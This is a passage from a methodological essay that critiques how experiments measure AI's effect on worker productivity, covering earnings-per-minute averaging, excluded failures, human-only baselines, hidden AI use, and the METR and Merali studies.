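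The mean of individual rates is also very sensitive to short times, much as average completion time is to long ones. If the fastest AI-assisted worker had pasted in a chatbot's answer after 1 minute and the slowest had taken 39, the group's total would still be 60 minutes, but the mean of individual rates would rise to $5.38 per minute, nearly six times the human-only figure.

An ordinary regression of each person's EPM on whether they had AI estimates the difference between the groups' mean individual rates. Papers that use this regression may not mention that it involves a choice of average, and the same averaging problem appears in Merali's published tables. Readers can check the result against each group's total pay and total minutes, or at least its average completion time. If EPM rises by half while average time barely falls, a few very fast submissions probably account for most of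 the gain.

### Work that fails the threshold

Researchers also have to decide whether to include submissions that earn nothing. In the experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, Merali's analysis of earnings covers the 437 submissions with a grade of at least 2, while the analysis of grades excludes only zeros and covers 479.

Leaving out failures can make AI appear to raise earnings per minute when it lowers them. Suppose ten people without AI take 20 minutes each and nine of them pass, while ten people with AI take 15 minutes each and six pass. At $15 per pass, earnings per minute among those who passed rise from $0.75 to $1.00, a 33% increase. But the people without AI earned $135 in 200 minutes, or about $0.68 per minute, and the people with AI earned $90 in 150 minutes, or $0.60 per minute. Across everyone in each group, AI lowered earnings per minute by 11%.

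The bias can also hide a benefit. For example, a strong worker might pass in 15 minutes without AI, while a weak one fails after 30. With AI, the strong worker passes in 12 minutes and the weak one passes in 25. Both did better, but the mean rate among submissions that passed falls from $1.00 to about $0.93 per minute because it now includes the weak worker's lower rate. If the failure is scored as zero, the mean rises from $0.50 to about $0.93.

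In both examples, AI affects who passes, so those who passed are not comparable across groups. Counting failures as zero pay and keeping their minutes in the calculation restores the comparison between the full groups. Excluding people for failing an earlier test does not create this bias. Merali's translators completed their qualifying text before anyone had AI, so AI could not influence who remained.

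Counting a failed submission as zero earnings is not always accurate, because real clients often ask for a revision, and the freelancer then gets paid after spending more minutes on the job. Zero also has no logarithm, so researchers who analyze log earnings need to separately report the share of submissions that passed.

It is reasonable to remove submissions from people who weren't really taking part, but identifying them by typing patterns or failed attention checks, applied equally to both groups, is safer than using grades. Merali notes that grades of 0 or 1 typically reflected ignored instructions or signs of bot use, but honest participants sometimes do bad work too.

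### Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT experiment

Noy and Zhang brought earnings per minute into research on chatbots and named it as the main measure of productivity in their registered plan. They ran their experiment between January 27 and February 21, 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5.

About two fifths of the 453 participants were managers, and the others included consultants, data analysts and human resources professionals. On average, participants had about ten years of experience in their occupation and earned around $70,000 a year. Each did two writing tasks designed for their occupation, in random order. The tasks included press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails, and were meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Most participants said they had done similar tasks before.

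#### Signing up and checking activity

Between the two tasks, participants registered for either ChatGPT or Overleaf. To keep the groups comparable, the researchers had the ChatGPT group upload three screenshots of themselves entering prompts and the Overleaf group upload three screenshots of documents they had created there. Fewer than 5% of the Overleaf group said they used the editor for the second task.

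In the ChatGPT group, 92% registered and 80% used the chatbot on the second task. About 10% to 20% of the other group also used it, although the researchers had not offered it to them. Comparing the two groups therefore understates ChatGPT's effect on the people who used it.

The minute-by-minute snapshots of each text helped detect this use, because a large block of text that appears all at once probably came from somewhere else. The snapshots also gave a measure of active time. The main results use participants' self-reported times, and they look very similar with active time.

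#### The pay schemes

The researchers paid participants $10 for taking part and randomly assigned them to one of three bonus schemes. Two fifths had the linear rule and two fifths had the convex rule. The remaining fifth, whose time was fixed at 15 minutes per task, also earned $1 per point but would lose the bonus if the snapshots showed they had stopped early. Pay averaged $17 an hour, compared with a standard rate of $12 on Prolific.

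#### Allowing for dropout

Because dropout was higher in the ChatGPT group, Noy and Zhang calculated Lee bounds, a method the economist David Lee developed for experiments in which the treatment affects who stays in the study.

Of every 100 people assigned to each group, about 94 finished without ChatGPT and 89 with it. To make the numbers equal, a researcher removes 5 of the 94. Removing the 5 slowest gives the smallest plausible time saving from ChatGPT, and removing the 5 fastest gives the largest. Apart from sampling error, the effect on people who would have finished in either group should lie between these two estimates, as long as being in the ChatGPT group never led anyone to finish who would otherwise have dropped out. Noy and Zhang report that their findings hold up well under this test.

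#### Results

On the second task, people without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average, and people with access to it took 11 minutes (40%) less. Graders also scored their work 18% higher, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Among people who had to work for exactly 15 minutes, ChatGPT raised grades by 0.33 standard deviations. That is close to the main result, but the group was small and the confidence interval includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that ChatGPT improves writing when time is fixed.

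Most of the gain came from ChatGPT's own text. A third of the ChatGPT group said they submitted its first answer without changes. Those who said they edited the text spent an average of 3.3 minutes working after pasting it in. People who worked longer after pasting did not get higher grades, and users' submissions scored no better than ChatGPT's unedited answers.

The graders did not check facts. Noy and Zhang considered tasks that required accurate information but thought checking the answers would use too much of the grading budget. A pay rule can reward only what graders notice, so a fluent text with a false claim might earn full pay in the study and cause trouble in a real job.

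#### The earnings figure

In their March 2023 working paper, Noy and Zhang wrote that they measured productivity "as earnings per minute", but that paper and the published article report time and grades separately. Earnings are still easy to estimate from the published averages for people on the linear and convex schemes. On the second task, those without ChatGPT took 27 minutes and got a grade of 3.80, while those with access to it took 17 minutes and got 4.53.

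If every grade point pays $1, earnings rise from 14.1 to 26.6 cents per minute, or 89%. Speed alone would have raised them by 59% and grades alone by 19%, and these gains multiply (1.59 × 1.19 = 1.89). Under a flat fee, only the 59% gain from speed would remain. These rates are average pay divided by average time, and the mean of individual rates would probably differ.

The registered plan also included a more cautious measure, earnings over a full hour, which counts the time left after the task at the rate for ordinary surveys. Noy and Zhang assumed this rate was $1 per 5 minutes. Earnings per minute treats each saved minute as if the worker could fill it with equally well-paid work, but participants on Prolific may have no better option than ordinary surveys.

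One way to account for the time saved is to add 20 cents for each minute left in the hour. Without ChatGPT, a participant would earn $3.80 for the task and $6.60 in the other 33 minutes, for a total of $10.40. With access to it, the participant would earn $4.53 for the task and $8.60 in the other 43 minutes, for a total of $13.13. This is a gain of 26%, compared with 89% in earnings per minute. Both figures use the same times and grades, and most of the difference comes from the assumption about what people do with the time they save.

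### Whether incentives change the results

Noy and Zhang found virtually identical effects under the linear and convex pay schemes, so ChatGPT's benefits did not disappear when high grades paid more. This is weak evidence about whether incentives matter in general, because both schemes paid for quality and no group worked for a flat fee. The extra $3 for high grades also gave participants little reason to work differently, since editing the chatbot's text did not raise their grades.

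Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested incentives more directly by rewarding different qualities. They recruited 200 people on Prolific to write a short story of 250 to 350 words and another 400 to write a product pitch for a digital camera in 100 to 125 words. In each experiment, they randomly assigned half the participants to use a chatbot running GPT-5 mini and half to write alone.

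They also randomized the type of bonus. In each experiment, they promised half of the participants a bonus for originality, which only the most original entries would receive, and the other half a bonus for technical quality, with no limit on the number of winners. For the pitch, a score of 8 out of 8 would pay $2, 6 or 7 would pay $1, and anything lower would pay nothing.

The reward affected how much text people took from the chatbot. Among participants who wrote the pitch with AI, Jo and Raghavan traced a median of 67% of the text to the chatbot in the originality group, against 87% in the technical quality group. The originality group's pitches also differed more from one another on six of the seven main measures of similarity. In the story experiment, most differences were in the same direction but too small to rule out chance, with only 50 people in each group.

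Pitches and stories written for the originality bonus scored somewhat lower on technical quality. An AI model, GPT-6-Luna, assigned these scores. It graded each story three times and gave about three quarters of them the same scores each time. A consistent grader can still be biased, so the researchers also compared the model's scores with one person's grades for 40 stories.

AI saved little time in the story experiment. People wrote for an average of 18.6 minutes with the chatbot and 20.6 without it, a reduction of about 10%. Jo and Raghavan suggest that the promised bonuses discouraged participants from simply accepting the chatbot's drafts. This is plausible, but they had no group without a bonus to test it. The time limits also restricted how large the difference could be, because everyone had to write for at least 5 minutes and had at most 20, plus 5 more to meet the word limit.

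The experiment is better evidence that people respond to the bonus and the instructions together than that they respond to money alone. Participants in the originality group read that they were entering a story competition with thousands of submissions, while the others read that they were completing an assignment for a writing class. These instructions could have changed how people wrote even without a bonus.

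Jo and Raghavan paid everyone who completed the work a flat bonus of $1 for a story or $0.50 for a pitch, rather than judge every text for payment. Participants learned this only after they had finished, so it could not have affected their writing. But total pay divided by time would not reflect quality, so a researcher would have to use the promised bonuses to calculate a meaningful TEPM from the data. Including the $4 for taking part, a pitch that took 12 minutes would then earn $0.50 per minute with a perfect score and $0.33 with a score of 5.

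Recalculating earnings under a different pay rule shows how much the measure depends on the rule, but it can't show how people would have worked under the new rule, because they wrote their submissions with the original one in mind. A consultant who knows that a grade of 5 earns the full bonus has no financial reason to spend another ten minutes trying for a 7. Applying the convex rule to that consultant's report afterward would make AI look less useful for excellent work than it might be if such work had earned more. To learn what AI does for people whose clients pay for excellence, researchers have to offer that kind of pay from the start.

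## The human-only group

Researchers measure gains in completion time or earnings per minute against what people would have achieved without AI, so a mistake in the human-only baseline distorts the result as much as a mistake in timing or grading the AI-assisted group. They can build the baseline in several ways, but every method requires people who actually work without AI.

### Ways to form a baseline

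Separate groups are the simplest choice. Each person works either with AI or without it, so nothing a person learns from the AI can affect the human-only results, and everyone can do the same task. But people differ a great deal in speed and skill, and only large groups average those differences out. Peng and colleagues' groups were small, which is one reason their confidence interval was so wide.

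Another option is to have each person do one task with AI and a similar one without it. Comparing people with themselves removes many of the differences between them. Let σ be the standard deviation of the results, and ρ the correlation between a person's results with AI and without it. The square of the standard error of the measured effect is then:

Separate groups of *n* people each: 2σ² ÷ *n*

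The same *n* people working both ways: 2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ *n*

If the correlation ρ between a person's results with and without AI is 0.5, then 50 people who work both ways give as precise an estimate of AI's effect as two separate groups of 100 each. However, each person needs two tasks of similar difficulty, and doing the first can affect how they do the second.

Researchers can also randomize task by task, as METR did in its 2025 trial of open-source programmers. Each person then supplies many comparisons and can do their own real work, even though no two people have the same tasks. But the tasks may affect each other. For example, a programmer working without AI may have to change code that an AI wrote for an earlier task. Participants also choose which tasks to submit, which became a serious problem when METR repeated the trial.

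Finally, an experiment with separate groups can start with a task that everyone does without AI to measure each person's skill, as Merali's and Noy and Zhang's experiments did. This lengthens the session, and a single task is a rough measure because a good translator may do poorly on it.

### Order and learning effects

People often get faster with practice, and they also slow down as they get tired. Suppose translators need 30 minutes for a text, AI saves 10, and practice on the first text saves 4 on the second. If everyone works without AI first, the times are 30 and 16 minutes, and AI appears to save 14. If everyone uses AI first, the times are 20 and 26, and AI appears to save only 6. Giving half of the translators each order and averaging the two results gives the correct answer, 10 minutes.

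This remedy fails if using AI changes how people later work without it. If the translators who used AI first picked up a method that saved them another 3 minutes on the next text, they would take 20 minutes with AI and 23 without, and the average apparent saving would fall to 8.5 minutes. Having everyone do the human-only task first avoids that problem, but it mixes the effect of practice with the effect of AI. To separate the two effects, researchers need some people to do both tasks without AI.

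### The 2024 illustrators' experiment

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*. In August and September 2024, 219 professional and student artists each drew two illustrations of passages from well-known novels. The researchers recruited the artists through Chinese social media, a freelance website and art schools. Their average age was about 23, and roughly a quarter had held a full-time job in art or design.

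Everyone drew the first picture without AI. For the second, the researchers randomly chose 168 artists to have access to Tiamat, an image generator similar to Midjourney, and had the other 51 work without AI again. Artists had up to 150 minutes for each picture. They earned 100 yuan plus a chance at prizes of 2,000 to 10,000 yuan for the best pictures. Twelve experts graded the pictures from 0 to 100 without knowing who had used AI, and at least five experts graded each picture.

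The researchers estimated the effect of access to AI with this equation:

*Y* = β·*AI* + π + γ + ε

*Y* is either the time an artist spent on a picture or the picture's grade. *AI* equals 1 if the artist had access to Tiamat for that picture and 0 otherwise. π is a constant for each artist that accounts for lasting differences in speed and skill. γ is a constant for each of the two tasks that accounts for changes affecting everyone between them, such as practice or fatigue. With two tasks, β is the average change in the group that gained AI minus the average change in the group that never had it. In the translation example, times would fall by 14 minutes in one group and 4 in the other, giving the correct estimate of a 10-minute reduction.

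#### What the artists did

Access to AI cut the time per picture by 24 minutes (p < 0.001). Only 79% of the group with access used the tool. If access made no difference to those who didn't use it, the users saved about 24 ÷ 0.79 = 30 minutes per picture. Grades rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25).

The time saving partly reflects artists' choice to stop earlier when they used AI. The researchers took a snapshot of each picture every 15 minutes from recordings of participants' screens or workspaces, and experts graded the snapshots. Artists who used AI reached an average score of 53 after 15 minutes, a level that took them 60 minutes without it. Their pictures improved slowly after that, and beyond 90 minutes the advantage in score was no longer statistically significant. Most artists worked up to the 150-minute limit without AI, while many stopped after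 about an hour with it. The limit may also have hidden part of the saving, since some artists would probably have worked longer without AI.

The 51 artists who never had AI make these findings more convincing. Their pictures improved at about the same pace in both tasks, so practice does not explain the fast start with Tiamat. However, only the group with AI access had a 30-minute training session before the second picture. If the session tired people or warmed them up, that would look like an effect of AI.

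The uneven split also made the main comparison somewhat less precise. Chen and colleagues put three quarters of the artists in the AI group so they could study AI users in detail. Comparing groups of 168 and 51 people is about as informative as comparing two groups of 78, which would take 156 people instead of 219.

The control group matters even more for claims about individuals. Chen and colleagues report that 36% of the illustrators drew a worse picture with AI, and attribute this to weaker motivation. But even if AI had no effect, about half of the artists would score lower the second time by chance. Time and quality changed in different patterns in the two groups (p = 0.005), which is good evidence that AI changed how artists traded time against quality, but does not identify which artists the tool harmed.

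#### Using the first task

In the group without AI, the grades for the two pictures had a correlation of 0.43. An artist who scored one standard deviation below average on the first picture could therefore expect to score only 0.43 standard deviations below on the second, an improvement of more than half a standard deviation from regression to the mean alone. Researchers who report large gains for people who did badly on the first task have to subtract the gains that similar people made without AI. The weakest quarter of artists gained the most from Tiamat, but the differences between quarters could be due to chance.

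Among artists who used AI, the correlation between the first picture and the second was only 0.13. By the formula above, comparing each artist with themselves would take 87 artists to be as precise as comparing two separate groups of 100. With a correlation of 0.43, it would take only 57. If AI changes who does well, a person's result without it predicts their result with it less well.

Subtracting the first score from the second, as the equation above does, makes the comparison more precise only when the correlation between them is above 0.5. At 0.43, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the change is 2 × (1 − 0.43) = 1.14 times the variance of the second score alone, so subtraction adds a little noise. A regression that estimates how strongly the first score predicts the second, and adjusts by that amount, reduces the variance to 1 − 0.43² = 0.82 times that of the second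 score alone, so the experiment needs about 18% fewer people.

### Secret use of AI

None of these designs works if people in the human-only group use AI anyway. Some do, because a chatbot is free, quick and often better than they are at the task. Some participants did so in Noy and Zhang's experiment, soon after ChatGPT's release, and the temptation has grown since. Among the illustrators who had to work without AI in 2024, 84% had already used a language model and 78% had used an AI image tool, so most knew how to use the banned tools.

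*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check on a newer group of online workers, more than 420 people from Prolific who answered test questions without AI assistance. On questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of reasoning and language problems, they were right 24% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was right 61.6% of the time. Even if the participants' own answers had all been wrong, at most 24 ÷ 61.6 = 39% of the answers could have come from a model that accurate. The true share was probably much lower, since people do get some of these questions right. The limit depends on the chatbot, and would be higher for a less accurate one.

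#### How much it shrinks the effect

Suppose a task takes 30 minutes without AI and 18 with it, and everyone in the AI-assisted group uses AI. The table shows what happens when some of the human-only group uses it too. The last column gives the number of participants needed to detect the effect as reliably as 100 would if nobody in the human-only group used AI.

| Secret users in human-only group | Human-only average | Apparent saving | Participants needed |
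|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 min | 12 min (40%) | 100 |
| 10% | 28.8 min | 10.8 min (38%) | 123 |
| 25% | 27 min | 9 min (33%) | 178 |
| 50% | 24 min | 6 min (25%) | 400 |
| 75% | 21 min | 3 min (14%) | 1,600 |

Low rates of secret AI use in the human-only group shrink the measured effect slightly, but high rates can hide a large effect. The number of participants needed rises steeply because halving an effect quadruples the sample required to detect it. The measured gain in earnings per minute also shrinks. With a fee of $15 and no secret use, total earnings divided by total minutes rises from 50 cents without AI to 83 cents with it, a gain of 67%. If half of the human-only group secretly uses AI, that group earns 62.5 cents per minute, and the measured gain falls to 33%.

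If a share *a* of the AI-assisted group and a share *c* of the human-only group use AI, the measured time saving is (*a* − *c*) times the saving for users. Dividing by *a* − *c* gives the saving for users. Noy and Zhang measured a saving of 11 minutes when 80% of the AI-assisted group and 10% to 20% of the human-only group used ChatGPT. The saving for users was therefore about 16 to 18 minutes, provided that the offer of ChatGPT affected only the people who used it and that secret users in the human-only group saved as much time as users in the AI-assisted group.

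Participants who secretly use AI may save less time, because hiding it takes time. Someone who retypes a chatbot's answer, or waits before submitting to look honest, may even take longer than an honest participant. Secret use would then make AI look more helpful than it is.

Removing the secret users can also distort the estimated saving. Suppose a group of ten contains three hurried people, who take 20 minutes without AI, and seven careful ones, who take 30. The group averages 27 minutes. If AI saves everyone 10 minutes, a similar group with AI averages 17. If the three hurried people in the human-only group secretly use AI, that group's average falls to 24 minutes and the apparent saving is only 7. If the researchers remove those three, the average rises to 30 and the apparent saving is 13, which is too high because hurried people have been removed from only one group. It is safer to keep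 everyone in the main comparison, report the rate of secret use and correct for it as above.

#### Checks on secret use

A custom website can record how a text develops, as Noy and Zhang's did, which reveals pasted passages. This requires no effort from participants, but the site records only what happens in its own window. A person who retypes chatbot output from a phone will look like an ordinary writer, except perhaps for typing steadily with few revisions.

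Chen and colleagues used screen recordings and artists' own reports to identify who had used AI. A screen recording covers every program on the computer but misses anything done on a second device, and recording often fails when participants do it themselves. Only 146 of the 219 artists supplied usable video, and they were about two years older on average than the rest.

Blocking paste slows down copying an answer but doesn't prevent it. At 40 words a minute, a person can retype a 250-word press release in just over six minutes. The block also hinders honest writers who draft in another program or move paragraphs around. If only the human-only group faces it, the experiment measures this inconvenience along with the effect of AI. If both groups face it, the AI-assisted group can hardly use a chatbot normally. Recording what people paste provides more information and slows nobody down. Attention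 checks are no substitute because they test whether a person reads the instructions, not who wrote the text.

Having a moderator watch each session live, as in Stewart and colleagues' study of product designers, is probably the strongest safeguard against AI use, but it is expensive. Researchers can also reduce the temptation by giving the human-only group something comparable to do, as Noy and Zhang did with their mock sign-up.

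### METR's rerun

Even a perfect check on secret AI use would not help if people refuse to work without AI. METR ran into this problem when it repeated its 2025 trial with newer tools. The new experiment began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 from the original trial and 47 new recruits. They had a median of 10 years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new recruits' projects were more varied than those in the original trial and included some that were smaller and newer.

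The procedure was the same as before, but the pay fell from $150 an hour to $50. METR published the results in February 2026. Negative numbers mean that tasks took less time when AI was allowed.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Rerun, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Rerun, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

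Both intervals for the rerun include zero, so neither result shows by itself that AI saved time. The change from +19% to −18% also compares 16 people with only the 10 who came back. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post about the rerun, objects to online claims that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. The objection is fair, since the figure describes 10 people, and METR calls the data an unreliable signal.

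*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated an intermediate time saving of 6% across all the tasks, using the same kind of regression on log times as the original trial.

#### Why METR thinks AI helped more than this

METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound because the people and tasks missing from the study were probably those that AI helped most. A growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even when they were paid and could choose the tasks. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

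Withholding tasks from a study can greatly change the average time saved. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI shortens six of them by 10% and four by 60%, so it saves 30% of the total time. If the developer withholds those four tasks from the study, the measured saving is 10%.

Unfinished tasks probably added to the bias. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest human-only tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

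#### Doubts about that argument

METR's reasoning depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up. In the 2025 trial they were wrong about its average effect by about 40 percentage points, and they might withhold tasks simply because doing them by hand is unpleasant. But developers can misjudge the average and still rank their tasks correctly. TFD examined this using the forecasts developers made before METR assigned each task. AI saved 12% on tasks they had expected it to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The difference weakly supports METR. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation because it gave a larger difference, and did not report how uncertain the estimates were.

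The size of the bias is also unclear. METR says that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks. If the withheld tasks made up a fifth of developers' working time and AI shortened them by 40%, the 6% saving in TFD's analysis would rise to about 13%. TFD's own deliberately generous guess was 20%, which assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing developers gained as much as the person in the study whom AI helped most. This guess is probably too high, since METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld.

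Other problems could make AI look better than it is. Some developers told METR that they had started choosing tasks that suited AI agents. The time saved on such tasks overstates the gain on the work they used to do, and the new tasks may be worth less. In a post from May 2026, METR showed that the speedup on old tasks, the speedup on new tasks and the change in the value of what people produce can differ substantially. Some developers also said that their finished work differed with AI, for example in code quality or the number of tests, so the same task did not always lead to comparable work.

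The pay, the projects and the AI tools all changed between the two trials, so their effects cannot be separated. METR believes that the lower pay contributed to the refusals but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. METR is probably right that its data understate the time these developers saved, but the rerun gives no reliable estimate of the amount.

### Doing without a human-only group

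METR's post lists several ways around the problem, including shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. Randomizing by developer instead of by task would remove the temptation to withhold particular tasks, but asking some people to give up AI completely would lead more people to refuse. It would also bring back the large differences between people that task-by-task assignment removes.

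Surveys avoid refusals. In 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI, though METR doubts the gains are that large.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes replacing the human-only group with an estimate. Researchers would estimate how long a task takes a person without AI, then time somebody doing it with the latest tools. The post estimates that testing one model on 50 tasks, each taking about an hour with AI, would cost roughly $10,000. Its example task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter (a program that runs JavaScript code), which it estimates would take 80 hours without AI. The method's weakness is that nobody checks the estimate. If a person with AI finishes the interpreter in 4 hours, the calculated speedup is 20 times,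 but the true speedup is only 10 times if the job would have taken 40 hours by hand.

#### METR's November 2026 pilot

METR's pilot, published on November 30, 2026, kept random assignment but gave everyone AI. Participants had to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing AI model. Those using Opus 4.6 took 1.8 times as long to reach the same result as those using the newer Fable 5. METR released the pilot as a research note, which goes through less review than its main posts.

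The design avoids the problems that spoiled the rerun. Nobody has to give up AI, so enthusiastic users have less reason to refuse to take part. METR sets the tasks, so participants can't withhold any. Participants assigned the older model could still secretly use the newer one, which would shrink the measured difference, as the table above shows.

But without a human-only group, the pilot's 1.8 is equally consistent with very different gains over working without AI. If people work as fast with Opus 4.6 as without AI, Fable 5 makes them 1.8 times as fast as they would be alone. If Opus 4.6 already makes them 1.5 times as fast, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slows them down as much as the early-2025 tools slowed METR's first group of developers, Fable 5 makes them about 1.5 times as fast.

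The 1.8 figure also applies only to the level of performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours. The speedup can be much larger or smaller at another level. In the illustrators' experiment, artists reached a score of 53 four times as fast with AI as without it, but those who worked for the full 150 minutes produced pictures of about the same quality either way. A single task also cannot show how the result would change for different work.

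Researchers could repeat the comparison with each new model and multiply the results, so two successive 1.8-fold gains would make a 3.2-fold gain. The errors would multiply too, and the first comparison would still need a human-only group. METR's 2025 trial is a poor starting point because its developers worked on their own varied tasks rather than a fixed one. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, another LessWrong post, considers it unlikely that anyone will ever repeat those measurements, because AI is now so common in software work. That may prove right for programmers unless researchers pay much more than METR did in the rerun.

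## Two experiments built on earnings per minute

Merali built two experiments around earnings per minute, both with a human-only group. They also tested how much more people gain from a better model, which a comparison of AI with no AI can't show. Merali ranked models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. AI researchers had found that language models predict text better at a steady rate as training compute grows, a pattern they call a scaling law, and Merali looked for a similar pattern in completion time and earnings. Readers can check the headline results against the published regression tables, where some hold up and others shrink a lot.

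### The translation experiment

Over 70% of the 300 translators had at least three years' professional experience. The texts were the parliamentary question about the harvest, three summaries of economics research, an anecdote about sponsorship in American college football and a passage of literary fiction. The translators rated the texts 3.53 out of 5 for similarity to their paid work. Those assigned a model had practice texts to get used to it.

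People without AI took 600.7 seconds per text on average. Those using any of the models took 413.8 seconds, a reduction of 31%. Average grades rose from 4.51 to 4.71, which Merali reports as not statistically significant (p = 0.148).

A second analysis left out the human-only group and compared the 1,392 results of AI users with one another. With each tenfold increase in a model's training compute, translators took 12.3% less time, received grades 0.25 points higher (0.18 standard deviations) and earned 16.1% more per minute, including bonuses. The strongest of the thirteen models had somewhat more than 100 times the training compute of the weakest.

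#### How many people worked alone

The 31% saving depends heavily on the human-only group, which was small. Only 108 of the 1,500 results came from translators working alone, because they were one of fourteen groups of about equal size. If each translator stayed in the same group for all five texts, those results came from about 22 people. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (Merali, 2024), the experiment's public registration, instead describes splitting the translators into groups "in each follow-up task", which would spread the 108 results over many more people. The total of 108 is also not a multiple of five, which hints that some translators changed groups between texts.

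Five results from one translator contain less information than five results from different translators, since a fast worker tends to be fast every time. The published standard errors are calculated as if the 1,500 results were independent, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the time saving of 87 to 287 seconds. If translators did stay in one group, and each person's results had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the standard error would be about 1.7 (√3) times as large and the interval would run from 14 to 360 seconds. AI would still save time, but the size of the saving would be very uncertain.

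By contrast, the figure in the text understates the evidence for the gain in grades. Graders gave Arabic translations 1.7 points less than Spanish ones on average, and some texts received lower grades than others, which makes a gain of 0.2 points hard to detect. Once Merali's regression accounts for language and text, the gain is 0.24 points with a standard error of 0.10, which is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02). It would no longer be significant if each translator stayed in one group and their grades were as strongly correlated as in the example above.

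#### The $1.18 per minute

The 16.1% gain is a rise of $0.19 on average earnings of $1.18 per minute, an average that is hard to get from the pay rule. At the AI users' average time of 6.9 minutes, the $1.67 fee for a text comes to $0.24 per minute. Even if every translation had won the bonus, total pay divided by total minutes would have been only $0.53. Merali does not explain the gap.

Most likely, $1.18 is the mean of individual rates, which a few very short times can push far above total earnings divided by total time. The tables fit this explanation. Earnings per minute had a standard deviation of about $2.37, twice the mean, which requires some extremely high rates. Hindi translators also earned $1.48 more per minute than Spanish translators, although their average time was only 29 seconds shorter. In log time, they were 43% faster. Both differences can hold only if many of the Hindi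 translators' times were very short and a few were very long.

If each language supplied a third of the results, the Hindi translators averaged about $2.18 per minute and the others about $0.70. Even with the bonus, a translator earns $2.18 per minute only by finishing in about 100 seconds, which is faster than most people can type a hundred words. Some translators probably pasted in the model's output. That can be good work, but it means a minority of very quick submissions strongly influences the earnings result.

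The evidence for the 16.1% gain is also weaker than the text suggests. Merali reports a p-value of 0.001, but the standard error in the table, $0.0755, implies about 0.01. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 29%.

#### Seconds and percentages

The 12.3% figure comes from a regression on time in seconds. Each tenfold increase in compute saved about 51 seconds, which is roughly 12% of the AI users' average of 414 seconds. But the standard deviation of the times was about 510 seconds, larger than the mean, so a few very slow translations strongly affect the estimate. A regression on log time reduces their influence and gives a safer estimate of about 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 16%. For a 70-fold increase in compute, which Merali calls a "GPT-jump" after the gap between successive numbered GPT models, the log regression gives a saving of about 16% rather than the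 reported 22.7%.

The choice between seconds and percentages matters even more for the finding about skill. Merali divided translators at the median time on the unaided first text and called the faster half high-skill. Each tenfold increase in compute saved the slower half 90 seconds and the faster half 21 seconds. Merali reports these savings as 21.1% and 4.9%, a more than fourfold difference (p = 0.017).

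Both percentages divide by the same average, 427 seconds, but the regression coefficients imply that, with a typical model, the slower half took about 600 seconds per text and the faster half about 233. Measured against their own averages, the slower translators saved 15% and the faster ones 9%. The p-value applies only to the difference in seconds, and people who take 2.6 times as long will save 2.6 times as many seconds if everyone speeds up by the same percentage. The results therefore cannot rule out that both halves gained equally in percentage terms. They do support the narrower claim that slower translators saved more time, and the registration had listed the comparison by baseline ability in advance. Speed is an imperfect measure of skill, though, since a careful translator may be slow.

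### The experiment with consultants, analysts and managers

Tasks in the 2025 experiment took about 26 minutes on average, compared with ten minutes for the earlier translations. Merali recruited more than 500 people. Most came through Prolific, and the rest were experienced professionals recruited directly. All participants reported earning more than $40,000 a year, and 79% had at least three years' experience in their field.

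Each occupation had three tasks. Five of the nine were non-agentic, meaning they needed only analysis and writing. In one, a data analyst had to judge from a table of test results which checkout page an online grocer should use. In another, a manager had to choose a steel supplier for a $50 million construction bid. The other four were agentic. In one, a manager drew up a plan to win back a lost client, including a Gantt chart (a bar chart of a project's schedule) made in a spreadsheet. In another, a manager had to use two long International Monetary Fund documents to correct a junior analyst's report on Greece that was full of wrong figures and probably written with AI.

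The AI-assisted group used one of thirteen models through a plain chat website. Merali reports that AI raised earnings per minute (EPM) by 81.3%, total earnings per minute (TEPM) by 146% and grades by 0.34 standard deviations.

The result for grades is more secure than the two earnings results. The average grade rose from 3.61 to 4.17 without adjustment, and after adjustment for occupation and task the gain was 0.60 points, more than three times its standard error. The choice of average makes little difference, since grades can only range from 0 to 7.

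#### Where the 81% comes from

In the raw data, people without AI averaged $0.98 per minute and people with AI averaged $1.47, a gain of $0.49, or 50%. Merali then ran a regression that accounts for each person's occupation and task. This adjustment is sensible because chance may have given one group more of the quick tasks. It raised the estimated gain slightly, to $0.56.

Expressing the $0.56 as a percentage requires dividing it by what people earned without AI. The published 81.3% equals $0.558 divided by $0.686, the constant in the adjusted regression. Because that regression includes occupations and tasks, its constant is the estimate for people without AI in one reference occupation doing one reference task, not the average of the human-only group. The estimates for other occupations and tasks add to it or subtract from it.

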